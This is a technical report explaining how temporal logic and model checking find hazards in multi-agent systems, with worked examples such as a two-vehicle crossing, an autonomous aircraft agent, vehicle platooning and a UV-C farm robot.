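# Temporal logic and model checking for finding hazardous behaviour in multi-agent systems

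## Agents, hazards and statements about time

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for statements about change over time, such as that a condition always holds, never holds or eventually holds. Model checking uses an algorithm to decide whether such a statement is true of a model of a system. Computer scientists combined the two around 1980 to find errors in programs that run concurrently, and companies have since applied the combination to circuits, communication protocols and device drivers. The same method suits multi-agent systems because their worst behaviour often depends on which agent acts when, and the possible orders of events soon become too numerous for a person to check by hand.

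In this report, an agent is a program or machine that chooses its own actions from what it observes and stores. Delivery robots are agents, and so are scripts that rewrite a server's settings when the load changes. Much current usage is narrower. For example, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) uses "AI agent" only for software in which a large language model plans and carries out actions towards goals that people have set. Model checking works with or without a language model, provided someone can write down what the agent may do in each situation. A multi-agent system consists of several agents whose actions affect one another or a shared environment.

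### Acceptable alone, hazardous together

In October 2025 DynamoDB, a database service in Amazon's cloud, went down in the N. Virginia region, disrupting other services there for nearly a day. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) identifies the trigger as a defect in the automation that maintains DNS records, which map a service's name to network addresses. Deeper weaknesses in the system then amplified the damage. In the account given by AWS, Amazon's cloud division, several programs called Enactors apply DNS plans to the service's endpoints. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks that it is newer than the one already in place. One Enactor made this check and was then unusually delayed. Meanwhile, another applied a much newer plan everywhere and began a clean-up, which deletes plans far older than its own. The delayed Enactor then wrote its old plan over the new one.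 In the reconstruction by Younas (2025), a programmer who modelled the incident, the clean-up then deleted that old plan while it was in use, which removed the DNS entries.

Each Enactor looks sensible on its own, because it checks before it writes and cleans up afterwards. Testing one Enactor alone would not have revealed the problem, because the outage required two Enactors and a particular order of steps.

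This also happens outside software. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, a guide to one method of hazard analysis, collect cases from aviation, spaceflight and road transport. One case involves the car ferries of Washington State. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. Although the device and the ferries both worked as designed, the rental cars disabled themselves on board, because every car on a ferry moves with its engine off. Nobody could drive them ashore, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

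Traditional analysis examines each component separately and then combines the results. As Leveson and Thomas point out, this assumes that components operate independently, that they behave the same alone as in the whole, and that no feedback loops connect them. Agents break these assumptions almost by definition, since each agent's next action depends on what the others have just done. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about language-model agents under a single organisation's control.

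### Hazard, accident and failure

Everyday speech runs these three words together, and the method depends on keeping them apart.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) defines an accident as an undesired or unplanned event that results in a loss, which can be death, injury, property damage, pollution or an abandoned mission. A hazard is an earlier state or event of the system that can lead to harm. Leveson and Thomas define it more precisely as a state that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of surrounding conditions. In their example of a nuclear power plant, the hazard is the release of radioactive material. Whether anyone dies also depends on the wind and the distance to the nearest town, which the plant's engineers don't control.

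A failure occurs when a component stops doing what its specification requires. Brake failure can cause a hazard but is not itself a hazard, and hazards can also arise when nothing has failed. The Mars Polar Lander had sensors on its legs to detect touchdown. As expected, unfolding the legs produced false signals in these sensors, but the software requirements did not mention this behaviour. The software interpreted the signals as a landing and shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. No component had failed, so an analyst looking only for broken parts would have missed this hazard.

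Hazards are the right target for model checking because they are conditions on the system itself and can be stated in terms of its states. Accidents usually depend on matters outside the model. Leveson and Thomas show how to turn a hazard into a requirement by inverting it, so "aircraft violate minimum separation" becomes "aircraft must satisfy minimum separation". Writing the same inversion in symbols produces the formula that a model checker tests.

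### Two vehicles and one crossing

Suppose two vehicles share a crossing with room for only one. Each vehicle cycles through four states in a fixed order.

| A vehicle that is | may move to | on condition that |
|---|---|---|
| away | waiting | (no condition) |
| waiting | cleared | the other vehicle is not crossing |
| cleared | crossing | (no condition) |
| crossing | away | (no condition) |

A vehicle is "cleared" when it has seen that the other is not in the crossing. Both vehicles start away from the crossing. Only one moves at a time, and the rules don't determine which. The hazard is that both are crossing at the same time. Neither vehicle gains from this, so it would be what the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* calls miscoordination, a failure to cooperate despite shared goals, rather than a conflict between agents that want different things.

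A global state records where both vehicles are, as a pair with vehicle 1 first. In (waiting, crossing), vehicle 1 waits while vehicle 2 is in the crossing. Each vehicle has four possible positions, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 global states, including any that the rules never lead to from the start.

The 16 states and the moves between them form a transition system. The standard definition, which Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, in *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications*, gave in 1986, has three parts (S, R, P):

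- S is a finite set of states, here the 16 pairs.
- R is the set of allowed moves, each of them a pair of states (s, t) such that the system can go from s to t in one step. Every state must have at least one move out of it.
- P assigns to each state the basic facts that are true there. In (waiting, crossing) these are waiting₁ and crossing₂, where the subscript gives the vehicle.

In the crossing model, 14 of the 16 states have two moves out, one for each vehicle. The exceptions are (waiting, crossing) and (crossing, waiting), where only the crossing vehicle can move. The model therefore has 30 moves, and every state has at least one move out.

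The model deliberately leaves open which vehicle moves next. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism. The analysis covers every option, so the modeller does not have to guess the timing. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, used the same convention for programs on several processors. At each step one processor executes one statement, and any processor can be the one that does so. He noted that the scheme of states, transitions and a starting state would also fit robot-driving programs, engineering systems and biological systems, as long as they change in discrete steps.

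A path is a sequence of states in which each follows from the one before by an allowed move. Because no state is a dead end, any finite path can go on for ever, and temporal logic takes the infinite paths as its basic objects. Here is one, in which vehicle 1 does all the moving:

(away, away) → (waiting, away) → (cleared, away) → (crossing, away) → (away, away) → and so on for ever.

It is a dull path, but a legal one, and it will be useful below as the solo path.

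### Statements about one path

Until the 1970s, research on program correctness mostly dealt with programs that compute something and stop. An operating system is meant to keep running, so its correctness depends on how it behaves as it runs. Pnueli proposed describing such programs in temporal logic, which he adapted from logicians' work on tense. His version had operators for "always" and "sometimes". Adding "next" and "until" gives what is now called linear temporal logic, or LTL.

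An LTL formula is true or false of a single path s₀, s₁, s₂, … Besides the usual "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "if … then" (→) it has four operators. If p and q stand for facts about a state:

- **X p** ("next p") is true when p holds at s₁.
- **G p** ("always p", G for globally) is true when p holds at every state of the path.
- **F p** ("eventually p", F for finally) is true when p holds at some state of the path.
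- **p U q** ("p until q") is true when q holds at some state sᵢ and p holds at every state before sᵢ.

The future includes the present, so F p is true at s₀ if p holds there. "Until" is stronger than in ordinary English, because q must eventually hold.

On the solo path, X waiting₁ is true because vehicle 1 is waiting after one step. F crossing₁ and G away₂ are also true. So is ¬crossing₁ U cleared₁, because vehicle 1 stays out of the crossing until it has clearance. Operators can also be nested. G F crossing₁ means that at every state of the path, vehicle 1 crosses then or later, so it crosses again and again. This is true on the solo path because the round never ends.

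A model has many paths, and by convention it satisfies an LTL formula only when every path from the starting state does. A formula's failure on a model therefore doesn't show that its negation holds, even though exactly one of the two is true on any single path. In the crossing model, F crossing₁ fails because vehicle 2 might make all the moves while vehicle 1 stays away forever. Its negation, G ¬crossing₁, also fails because vehicle 1 crosses on the solo path.

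### Statements about all paths or some path

The future branches from (away, away), because either vehicle may go first, and it branches again at nearly every later state. Unrolling the transition system from its starting state gives an infinite tree whose branches are the paths. In *Design and Synthesis of Synchronization Skeletons Using Branching-Time Temporal Logic*, Clarke and Emerson (1981) worked with a logic for such trees, computation tree logic (CTL).

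CTL puts a path quantifier in front of each temporal operator, either **A** ("on all paths from here") or **E** ("on some path from here"). It allows only the combinations AX, EX, AG, EG, AF, EF, A[p U q] and E[p U q]. Each is true or false of a state, rather than of a path as in LTL. Their truth values at the starting state of the crossing model are as follows.

| Formula | Meaning | At (away, away) |
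|---|---|---|
| EX waiting₁ | after some next move, vehicle 1 is waiting | true: vehicle 1 may go first |
| AX waiting₁ | after every next move, vehicle 1 is waiting | false: vehicle 2 may go first |
| EF crossing₁ | vehicle 1 can get into the crossing | true: it does so on the solo path |
| AF crossing₁ | vehicle 1 is bound to get into the crossing | false: vehicle 2 may make every move |
| EG away₁ | vehicle 1 may stay away for ever | true, for the same reason |
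| AG away₁ | vehicle 1 never leaves "away" | false: it leaves on the solo path |
| E[¬crossing₁ U cleared₁] | on some path, vehicle 1 becomes cleared and stays out of the crossing until then | true: the solo path again |
| A[¬crossing₁ U cleared₁] | the same on every path | false: vehicle 1 may never become cleared |

The truth of a formula can change from state to state. At (crossing, waiting), AX away₁ is true because vehicle 2 cannot move, so the only possible next step is for vehicle 1 to leave.

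The path quantifiers make it possible to express what the system can still do. AG EF(away₁ ∧ away₂) means that from every state the system can reach, some continuation brings both vehicles back to the start. This is true of the crossing model. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis use a formula of the same shape for "the system can always be restarted" in *Model Checking*, the paper that accompanied their 2007 Turing Award, and note that LTL cannot express it. Clarke, Emerson and Sistla observed in 1986 that CTL also has gaps. It cannot express that something eventually happens on every path on which each process keeps getting its turn, so they had to change the meaning of the path quantifiers. Although either logic is adequate for most hazards, researchers argued for a long time about which was better for programs, with Pnueli and Leslie Lamport among the advocates of single paths and Clarke and Emerson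 on the side of branching.

### The hazard in symbols

The requirement that the two vehicles never share the crossing is, in LTL,

G ¬(crossing₁ ∧ crossing₂).

In CTL one can ask about the hazard directly:

EF(crossing₁ ∧ crossing₂),

that is, whether some path from the start leads to a state in which both vehicles are crossing. If the answer is yes, some path breaks the LTL formula. If the answer is no, every path obeys it. So the two carry the same information with the sign reversed, although no LTL formula is equivalent to the CTL one, because LTL always speaks of all paths. Someone whose tool accepts only LTL states that the hazard never occurs and treats a refutation as a find.

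Clarke, Emerson and Sistla asked the same question about a model of two processes that compete for a shared resource. Each process is in a noncritical, trying or critical region of its code, and one process moves at a time. The formula is EF(C₁ ∧ C₂), where Cᵢ means that process i is in its critical region. It is false for their solution, so the two processes can never both be in their critical regions at once. The vehicles follow different rules and have a fourth state, so this result does not apply to them.

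### Safety and liveness

A safety property is a statement that something bad never happens, and G ¬(crossing₁ ∧ crossing₂) is a typical one. A liveness property is a statement that something required eventually happens. For the crossing one might demand

G(waiting₂ → F crossing₂),

so that whenever vehicle 2 waits, it gets across at some later point. Pnueli drew much the same line in 1977 under the names invariance and eventuality. Mutual exclusion, the requirement that two programs are never in their critical sections together, was among his examples of the first, and an operating system's duty to answer every request was an example of the second.

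A finite path that ends with both vehicles in the crossing refutes the safety property, because nothing that happens afterwards can undo the violation. Only an infinite path can refute the liveness property, because however long vehicle 2 has waited, its turn may still come. The crossing model has such a path, in which vehicle 2 moves to waiting and then never moves again while vehicle 1 cycles through its states forever.

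The modeller must judge whether that path shows a real defect in the rules or only that the model permits an unrealistically lopsided scheduler. In the second case, the modeller adds a fairness assumption, a condition that rules out runs in which an agent is passed over forever. Clarke and his co-authors considered one version that admits only paths on which every process moves infinitely often, which excludes the path just described.

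Safety properties do not cover every hazard that concerns safety engineers. Leveson and Thomas list "UAV does not complete surveillance mission" among their sample hazards, and here the hazard is that something does not happen. This violates a liveness property if the mission has no deadline. Adding a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property, because a finite path that passes the deadline with the mission incomplete is enough to show a violation. Plain LTL and CTL have no clock, however, and "eventually" is true even if the event comes after a million steps. Pnueli noted the question of whether a system responds within 10 milliseconds or 10 seconds but set it aside.

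### What a model checker takes in and gives back

A model checker is a program that takes a transition system, a starting state and a temporal formula, and decides whether the formula holds in that state. Users describe each agent in a modelling language and the tool works out the combined behaviour, so they seldom list states and moves themselves. Younas, for example, wrote a simplified version of the AWS incident in Promela, the input language of the model checker Spin. Each part of the system becomes a separate process, and Spin explores the ways their steps can interleave. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* ports his model to TLA+, another modelling language, starting from a translation by ChatGPT.

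If the checker returns yes, the formula holds on every path of the model, whereas a batch of simulated runs covers only the orderings that happened to occur. When the formula fails, most tools also return a counterexample, a path that shows step by step how it fails. For the crossing, that would be a list of moves from (away, away) to the hazard. The first checker by Clarke and his colleagues returned only yes or no, and Michael Browne added counterexamples to its successor in 1984. Clarke later wrote that it was impossible to overestimate the feature's importance and that some people use model checking for nothing else.

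Clarke and Emerson introduced model checking in their 1981 paper, and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis developed it independently in France. Before that, verifying a program meant deriving its correctness by hand from axioms and inference rules, which could take several pages even for a very short program. Model checking replaces the hand-built proof with an exhaustive search of a model, so its verdict holds only for that model. The table of rules above has no entry for a vehicle that stalls halfway across or backs out again. If real vehicles do either, no search of the model will find it.

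## Modelling the agents and their surroundings

A model checker's verdict applies only to the model it checks, so most of the judgement in model checking goes into writing that model. The table for the crossing reflected several decisions, such as giving each vehicle four positions and letting only one vehicle move at a time. A modeller has to make the same kinds of decisions for any set of agents.

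### The parts of a model

For each agent i, the modeller writes down three things:

- a set Lᵢ of local states. A local state records everything that the agent's next action may depend on, such as its position, its current mode and the messages it has stored.
- a set Actᵢ of actions, usually including "do nothing".
- a selection rule, which lists the actions the agent may take in each local state. Where the rule lists several, the choice is nondeterministic.

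The environment includes everything that belongs to no agent, such as the weather, a door that is open or shut, or messages in transit. It has its own states, actions and rule. A global state is a tuple (lₑ, l₁, …, lₙ) containing the environment's state followed by each agent's state. A joint action lists what every agent and the environment do in one step, and a transition function maps a global state and a joint action to the next global state. The system can go from global state s to t if some joint action that the rules permit in s leads to t.

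The crossing table departs from this form at one point. A waiting vehicle may proceed if the other "is not crossing", so its rule reads the other vehicle's state directly, without the delay or error that any real sensor has. A more careful modeller could have each vehicle send a radio message on entering and on leaving. Each vehicle then needs to remember whether it last heard "occupied" or "free", which doubles its local states to eight. Each direction of the radio link is either empty or carries one of the two messages, so the environment has 3 × 3 = 9 states. The model grows from 16 global states to 8 × 8 × 9 = 576. The modeller must also decide whether the environment's moves include losing or delaying messages.

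### One move at a time or all at once

In an interleaved model, one agent acts at each step while the others do nothing. In a simultaneous model, all agents act together, each choosing its action based on the state before the step. Either convention can cause model checking to miss a real hazard or report one that cannot occur in the real system.

In a shorter version of the crossing model, without the state "cleared", a waiting vehicle looks and, if the other is not crossing, drives in, all in a single step. With interleaved moves, the hazard of both vehicles crossing at once cannot occur, because a vehicle enters only when the other is outside and the other cannot move during that step. The system can reach all of its nine global states except the hazard. With simultaneous moves, both vehicles in (waiting, waiting) see an empty crossing and drive in. The interleaved model therefore misses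 a real hazard if the vehicles rely on their own cameras. If a signal box admits one vehicle at a time, the hazard in the simultaneous model is a false alarm.

Interleaving can also produce false hazards. Suppose robot A is in cell 1 of a row, robot B is ahead of it in cell 2, and a shared clock moves both forward one cell per tick, so they never collide. An interleaved model lets A move first, into the cell that B still occupies, so the checker reports a collision that cannot happen. If the robots face each other instead, a simultaneous model has them swap cells in one tick without ever sharing a cell. A formula that forbids sharing a cell then misses the head-on collision, which the interleaved model would catch.

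One remedy is to divide actions into smaller steps. The full crossing table separates looking from driving in, so the other vehicle can move in between even when only one moves at a time. A model of the AWS outage that merged an Enactor's check and its write into one step could not have represented the delay between them. Another remedy is to let any non-empty group of agents move at each step. If each of n agents has one move available, that gives 2ⁿ − 1 possibilities per state instead of n, or 1,023 instead of 10 for ten agents. Such a model covers both conventions, but it still includes the collision that the shared clock rules out.

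### Assumptions about the environment

Nobody can model the physical world completely, so the modeller has to choose whether to allow too much behaviour or too little. An over-approximation allows everything the real environment can do, and usually more. If a formula holds on every path of this larger model, it also holds in reality, because the real paths are among those the checker examined. However, the checker may raise false alarms, since a reported path may need behaviour that never occurs. False alarms affect liveness properties most, because an unrestricted environment may never respond to the agent, so few "eventually" formulas hold without some assumption about how it responds.

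Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, recommend a coarse over-approximation of the agent's surroundings. They first work out from the agent's program which perceptions it can receive, then have the model checker try every combination of them. With k yes-or-no perceptions, that means up to 2ᵏ cases each time the agent takes in information. They add any assumptions about the world afterwards, as separate logical statements. They prefer this to a detailed simulation because a simulation also contains assumptions, but they are in its code, where users and even the modellers may overlook them.

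A real vehicle's sensors produce numbers, whereas the agent's rules use conditions such as "close enough". In the systems that Dennis and colleagues describe, a separate component translates between the two, for instance by turning coordinates into a statement that the vehicle is or is not near its intended position. This component determines which perceptions the agent can receive, and therefore what the environment model has to supply.

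### An unmanned aircraft, modelled by hand

In 2011 Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, applied these ideas to a gap in aviation regulation. A manufacturer of ordinary aircraft does not have to certify the pilot, because regulators assume a qualified crew. An autonomous aircraft may fly without one. The researchers therefore asked whether its controlling agent would obey the UK's Rules of the Air, a document of about 15,000 words, and began with three rules:

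1. When two aircraft approach head-on and might collide, "each shall alter its course to the right".
2. Near an aerodrome, an aircraft makes all turns to the left unless told otherwise.
3. An aircraft does not taxi without permission.

They wanted rules that could conflict, and the first two do when another aircraft approaches head-on near an aerodrome.

The model was written in Promela after consultation with researchers at BAE Systems, and it has four processes that exchange messages. The Executive makes the decisions, and a variable records its phase of flight, such as taking off or emergency avoidance. A sensor unit reports approaching objects, a navigation manager requests changes of heading, and air traffic control grants or refuses clearance. The sensor unit and the navigation manager raise alerts at arbitrary moments, without any simulation of the sky, aerodynamics or a second aircraft,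 and the checker covers every order in which these alerts might occur.

The three rules then became LTL formulas:

1. G(object approaching → direction is right)
2. G((changing heading ∧ near aerodrome ∧ ¬object approaching ∧ ¬told otherwise) → ¬direction is right)
3. G(taxiing → clearance given)

The second formula makes an exception when an object is approaching, so it gives collision avoidance priority in a conflict that the written rules leave open. Spin confirmed that all three formulas hold, taking milliseconds for each.

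Such a result applies to the Promela model. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that a model written separately for an existing aircraft may be inaccurate, in which case it provides no useful evidence for certification. One solution is to prove that the software implements the model. They tried checking the software itself instead.

### Checking the agent's own program

They rewrote the Executive in Gwendolen, a language for BDI agents, which are programs with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. A belief is an entry in the program's database, such as "waiting at ramp". A desire, or goal, is an entry for something the program is to bring about, and an intention is a goal for which it has selected a plan. These terms are metaphors for data structures and don't imply that the program has a mind.

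A Gwendolen programmer writes plans of the form

trigger : guard ← deeds.

The agent may carry out the deeds when the trigger occurs, for example a new belief or goal, and the guard is true of the agent's current beliefs and goals. The deeds can be actions, messages, or changes to the agent's beliefs and goals.

The tool that checks such programs is AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), which Dennis, Fisher and Webster describe in *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers*. An interpreter written in Java runs the agent's program, and the interpreter itself runs inside Java PathFinder, a special version of the Java virtual machine developed at NASA. Wherever execution could continue in more than one way, Java PathFinder saves the state, follows one option, and later returns to follow the others. This happens, for example, when parallel threads could run in different orders or when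 the simulated environment makes a random choice. After each step of the interpreter, AJPF looks up which beliefs, goals and other facts in the formula are true. It thereby builds a transition system from the running program and checks the formula against it.

AJPF's formulas are those of LTL without the operator X. Their basic propositions are that an agent believes something, has it as a goal, intends it or has just done it, or that something is perceptible in the environment. The designers left out X partly because a BDI program has no obvious "next step". The interpreter's author decides whether one step is a single rule of the language or a whole cycle of reasoning. The choice of step size therefore arises here too, and it has usually been made before anyone writes a formula.

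Running the actual program is slow. Dennis and colleagues measured this on an agent that assigns positions to four satellites, in an environment where each expected message might or might not arrive. AJPF took 5 minutes 25 seconds for the simplest of six formulas and 9 minutes 22 seconds for the fifth, and it ran out of stack memory on the sixth. They then used AJPF only to generate the transition system and checked it with Spin. Spin finished all six formulas, and its part took between 2 and 22 seconds. At least 95 per cent of the time went into executing Java code to discover the states. Exporting the model therefore saves the most time when an engineer wants to check many formulas on one program, although it adds a second tool whose reliability a certifier would have to accept.

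### The aircraft again, as a program

The Gwendolen version of the Executive had 44 plans. The sensor unit, the navigation manager and air traffic control became part of its Java environment. Webster and colleagues restated the three rules in terms of beliefs, writing B p for "the Executive believes p". The first became

G(B object approaching → B direction is right).

The program satisfied all three, but checking a single rule now took minutes or hours instead of milliseconds. The study gives no state counts for either version, so these rough times are the only measure of the difference.

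To test whether the method would catch a mistake, the researchers removed the priority of collision avoidance over navigation. The altered agent began to turn right to avoid the object and then turned left to follow its route. AJPF found the fault when it checked the first rule. This is modest evidence, since the researchers planted a single error and knew which formula it would break.

The code printed in the paper also suggests that the formula leaves a lot unchecked. The plan for an approaching object sets the direction to the right before it adds the belief "object approaching", so the formula holds when the belief appears because of the order in which the programmer wrote the deeds. The formula does check that nothing changes this direction while the belief lasts, which is how it exposed the planted fault. But an agent that ignored every alert would also satisfy the formula, because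 it would never add the belief.

The researchers then gave the agent more discretion. A human pilot who sees the oncoming aircraft bank to its left would also turn left, contrary to the written rule. When the researchers added plans that let the agent do the same, the first formula no longer held. They replaced it with three formulas, one for each case: the other aircraft intends to turn right, intends to turn left, or has no known intention. The agent satisfied all three. Aviators would have to judge whether these are the right formulas, since model checking can't establish that.

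### From bad outcomes to bad choices

The belief operator in these formulas belongs to a wider proposal. Traditional verification of a safety property tries to establish G ¬bad. Dennis and colleagues propose checking the agent's beliefs and choices instead, and Fisher, Dennis and Webster, in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, put the central requirement as

B(p → F bad) → G ¬Intends p.

If the agent believes that achieving p eventually leads to something bad, it never intends p.

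A weaker form requires that the agent never believes that anything bad has happened. Dennis and colleagues write this as G B ¬bad, but their explanation fits G ¬B bad better. The two differ when an agent has no belief either way, which violates the first formula but not the second. AJPF's belief operator applies only to simple facts, not to negations, so it can check only G ¬B bad, which an agent with no notion of the danger satisfies.

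The main practical gain is that the checker needs no model of physics. It explores the program's finite choices under every combination of perceptions, rather than the endless physical consequences of those choices. Engineers can also check one agent at a time. Fisher and colleagues also propose judging an agent's responsibility as we judge a person's. We call a person's conduct safe if they took the available information into account and competently made the safest choice they could see. Checking an agent's choices distinguishes one that enters danger because its beliefs about the world are wrong from one that knows of the danger and proceeds.

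Their examples show where the guarantee ends. A search-and-rescue robot may leave an area only if it believes that it has found a survivor or that the area is empty:

G(B can leave → (B found ∨ B area empty)).

AJPF verified this for a robot whose sensors report a survivor, or don't, at random. The robot can still leave a person under the rubble. To conclude that the area really is empty, one must also assume that the sensors detect every survivor, and test the sensors to support that assumption. A satellite cannot be guaranteed to stay on its path either, but the team could verify that whenever it detects that it has left the path, it eventually forms an intention to return. When a proof that the satellite would eventually regain its path failed, the researchers discovered several bugs. In one, a message that arrived during a recovery could make the satellite try to move to two places at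 once.

The limits are more serious for multi-agent systems. Suppose vehicle 2 has seen that the crossing is free and stored this as a belief. If vehicle 1 has driven in since then, vehicle 2 enters on outdated information. It passes a check of its choices because it did not choose anything it believed to be dangerous. Many of the hazards that make multi-agent systems difficult have this form. Fisher and colleagues would address it by verifying each agent separately and then deriving properties of the team, using explicit statements about how the agents communicate. Their example is a second rescue robot, which lifts rubble. If this robot always eventually believes the rubble is clear after it intends to free someone, then a message about a trapped person eventually leads it to believe that the person is free. This does not show that the message arrives or that the person is in fact free.

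The approach also requires the program to store beliefs and intentions that a tool can read. Fisher and colleagues note that the reasons behind a neural network's actions are often opaque, so they leave such controllers to other forms of analysis.

How much work the remaining assumptions do is clearer in the follow-up to the aircraft study, which extended the list to 23 properties. Some came from the Rules of the Air and others from interviews about good airmanship. In it Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, translate three different rules about collisions into one formula:

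G(B intruder aircraft → F B flight phase is emergency avoidance).

One of the three rules requires pilots to turn right, but the formula does not mention a turn. The paper treats the formula as adequate because a separate route planner then computes a path to the right and the flight controls follow it. The paper also assumes accurate sensors. Because "eventually" has no deadline, the formula is true even if the agent changes phase only after the collision.

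*Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, an earlier report by Webster, Fisher and colleagues on the first aircraft, indicates how much an imperfect sensor can reduce compliance with the head-on rule. They rebuilt the model for PRISM, a checker that computes probabilities, and gave the aircraft a sensor that recognises 95 per cent of approaching objects. The probability of obeying the rule throughout a run was then only 87 per cent, presumably because some runs contained more than one encounter.

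The follow-up study returned partly to modelling the world. For the rule that aircraft must stay at least 500 feet apart, Webster and colleagues built an environment with distances and positions, and verified that the agent kept its separation from an intruder in it. They also designed the agent to be easier to check. The Executive asks its subsystems for information one after another instead of accepting messages at any time, which protects it from overload and reduces the number of states. The checker found that a working version of the Executive violated one of the formal requirements. The researchers traced the error, corrected the program and checked it again, which is stronger evidence for the method than finding the planted fault.

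### A platoon of vehicles

A platoon is a line of vehicles that travel close together, each following the one in front automatically while a professional driver steers the leader. In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016) studied how several agents behave together, which belief-level checking does not address.

A vehicle that wants to join asks the leader for a place. If the place is in the middle, the leader tells the vehicle behind it to drop back until the gap is about 17 metres, and only then sends an agreement. The newcomer's driver changes lane by hand. The automatic speed control then takes over, and the automatic steering follows once the vehicle is less than 20 metres from the one ahead. Each vehicle's decisions come from a Gwendolen program, while ordinary control software keeps the speed and the lane. The team ran the same agent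 code in a driving simulator.

AJPF could not check several of these agents at once, and it does not represent time. Kamali and colleagues therefore used it only to check the program of one follower, under every possible combination of incoming messages and perceptions. For the platoon as a whole they used Uppaal, a model checker for timed automata, which are transition systems with clocks. In the Uppaal model, a small automaton represents each agent and reproduces only its inputs and outputs.

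The two kinds of check answer different questions about the same manoeuvre:

| Tool | What the tool examined | Example of a verified property | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AJPF | the program of one follower | if the vehicle never believes that it has received the leader's agreement, it never starts to change lane | about 12 hours |
| Uppaal | hand-built model of a leader and three vehicles | if a vehicle has received the agreement, the vehicle at the future gap has already made space | under 3 seconds |

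Both properties are needed. The first alone would let a vehicle change lane before there is space if the leader sent its agreement too early, and the second alone would let a vehicle change lane without waiting for agreement. Together, they ensure that vehicles change lane only once there is room, provided that a vehicle believes it has an agreement only when one has arrived. Uppaal also verified that a completed joining manoeuvre takes between 50 and 90 seconds.

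A theorem states when results from the two tools may be combined. For two vehicles, write the whole system as

S = V₁ ∥ A₁ ∥ C ∥ A₂ ∥ V₂,

where Aᵢ is an agent's program, Vᵢ the rest of its vehicle, C the communication between them, and ∥ means that the parts run together. Let V′ᵢ and C′ be versions of the vehicle and the communication without clocks, which permit everything the originals do. Let A′ᵢ be the small automaton that replaces the program. If each Aᵢ satisfies the agent property together with V′ᵢ and C′, and if the system with A′₁ and A′₂ in place of the programs satisfies the timing property, then S satisfies both.

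The first half of the proof uses the over-approximation argument that what holds under every combination of inputs also holds under the real ones. It also requires that the agent property concern one agent at a time. The second half requires that A′ᵢ have exactly the same timing behaviour as Aᵢ, which the authors justify by treating the agent's computation time as negligible. They also exclude formulas that mix agent properties with timing, such as a claim that an agent believes something will happen within five seconds.

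The weak point is the step from A to A′, because the researchers built the Uppaal automata by hand. They extracted formulas from these automata and checked them against the agent code, which shows some correspondence but not that the automata and the code behave identically. They planned to generate the automata from the code in future, using the export technique described above for AJPF.

The simplifications also removed some ways for agents to interfere with one another. The leader handles only one request at a time, so the model cannot show what happens when two vehicles ask to join at once. In the model, vehicles may fail to change lane in time, but they always succeed in opening a gap and closing up behind the vehicle ahead.

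The paper, like the aircraft study, reports no state counts, and its run times reflect the tools of 2016. The full design included two further procedures, one to keep the platoon safe when messages arrive late and one to dissolve it when the delay becomes unrecoverable. Adding these to the agent's program created too many states for AJPF to verify any property, so the researchers left them out of the verified code.

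## Writing a hazard as a temporal formula

A model checker tests the formula it receives, which may express less than the engineer meant. For example, the aircraft rule about turning right became a formula that does not include a turn. Engineers therefore need a method for translating a hazard into a formula, and a way to notice when the formula is wrong.

A farm robot makes a good example because its developers published most of the steps from the hazard to the running software. The robot drives along rows of strawberry plants at night and controls mildew with ultraviolet light (UV-C), which harms human eyes. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (Adam, Ye and colleagues, 2025) divides the robot's surroundings into a green zone more than 7 metres away, a yellow zone between 3 and 7 metres, and a red zone within 3 metres, where harm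 may occur. The paper concentrates on a worker who approaches from the side while the robot moves from one row to the next. The robot detects the worker only at less than 3.6 metres and turns the lamp off too late, a hazard the paper rates as critical and probable.

The hazard is that someone is in the red zone while the lamp is lit, and the requirement is its inversion:

G ¬(red ∧ lit).

This formula covers the whole system but doesn't specify what the detector or the controller must do. Two methods of hazard analysis supply requirements for these components.

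### From deviations and commands to formulas

HAZOP (hazard and operability study) starts from what each part of a design should do. A team combines each function with guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "other than", "early" and "late", and asks what would happen if the function deviated in that way. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *3.1 Identifying potential deviation from required behaviour* recommends HAZOP for finding deviations in what a robot senses, understands, decides and does. The University of York's *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour* (2021) adds that robots may need extra guide words.

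Some of the resulting formulas need a variant of "until" called "weak until", written W. The formula p W q is true when p holds up to a moment at which q holds, or forever if q never holds. In the earlier notation it is (p U q) ∨ G p, where ∨ means "or".

For the function "detect a person", "near" means that someone is in the yellow or red zone, and "seen" means that the robot has registered them.

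- "No" suggests that the robot never registers someone who comes near and stays. The requirement is G(near → F(seen ∨ ¬near)), where "∨ ¬near" excuses the robot if the person leaves first.
- "Late" suggests that the robot registers someone only in the red zone. The requirement is G((near ∧ ¬red) → (¬red W seen)).
- "Other than" suggests that the robot takes an untrained visitor for a trained worker. The requirement is G(seen as trained → trained).

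STPA, the method in the handbook by Leveson and Thomas, starts from commands instead. An unsafe control action is a command that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. In the handbook's example, the computer that controls an aircraft's automatic brakes might not give the brake command during the landing roll, give it during take-off, give it too late after touchdown, or release the brakes before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed.

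Each entry names the controller, the command, the way the command is unsafe, the context and the resulting hazard. This structure is easy to translate into logic. The context becomes the antecedent of an implication, the command becomes a fact about the named controller, and the way the command is unsafe determines the temporal operators. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) proposes such a translation into LTL, taking the contexts from a table of variable values.

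For the farm robot, "off" means the controller is holding the lamp off, and "drive" means it is commanding the robot to move.

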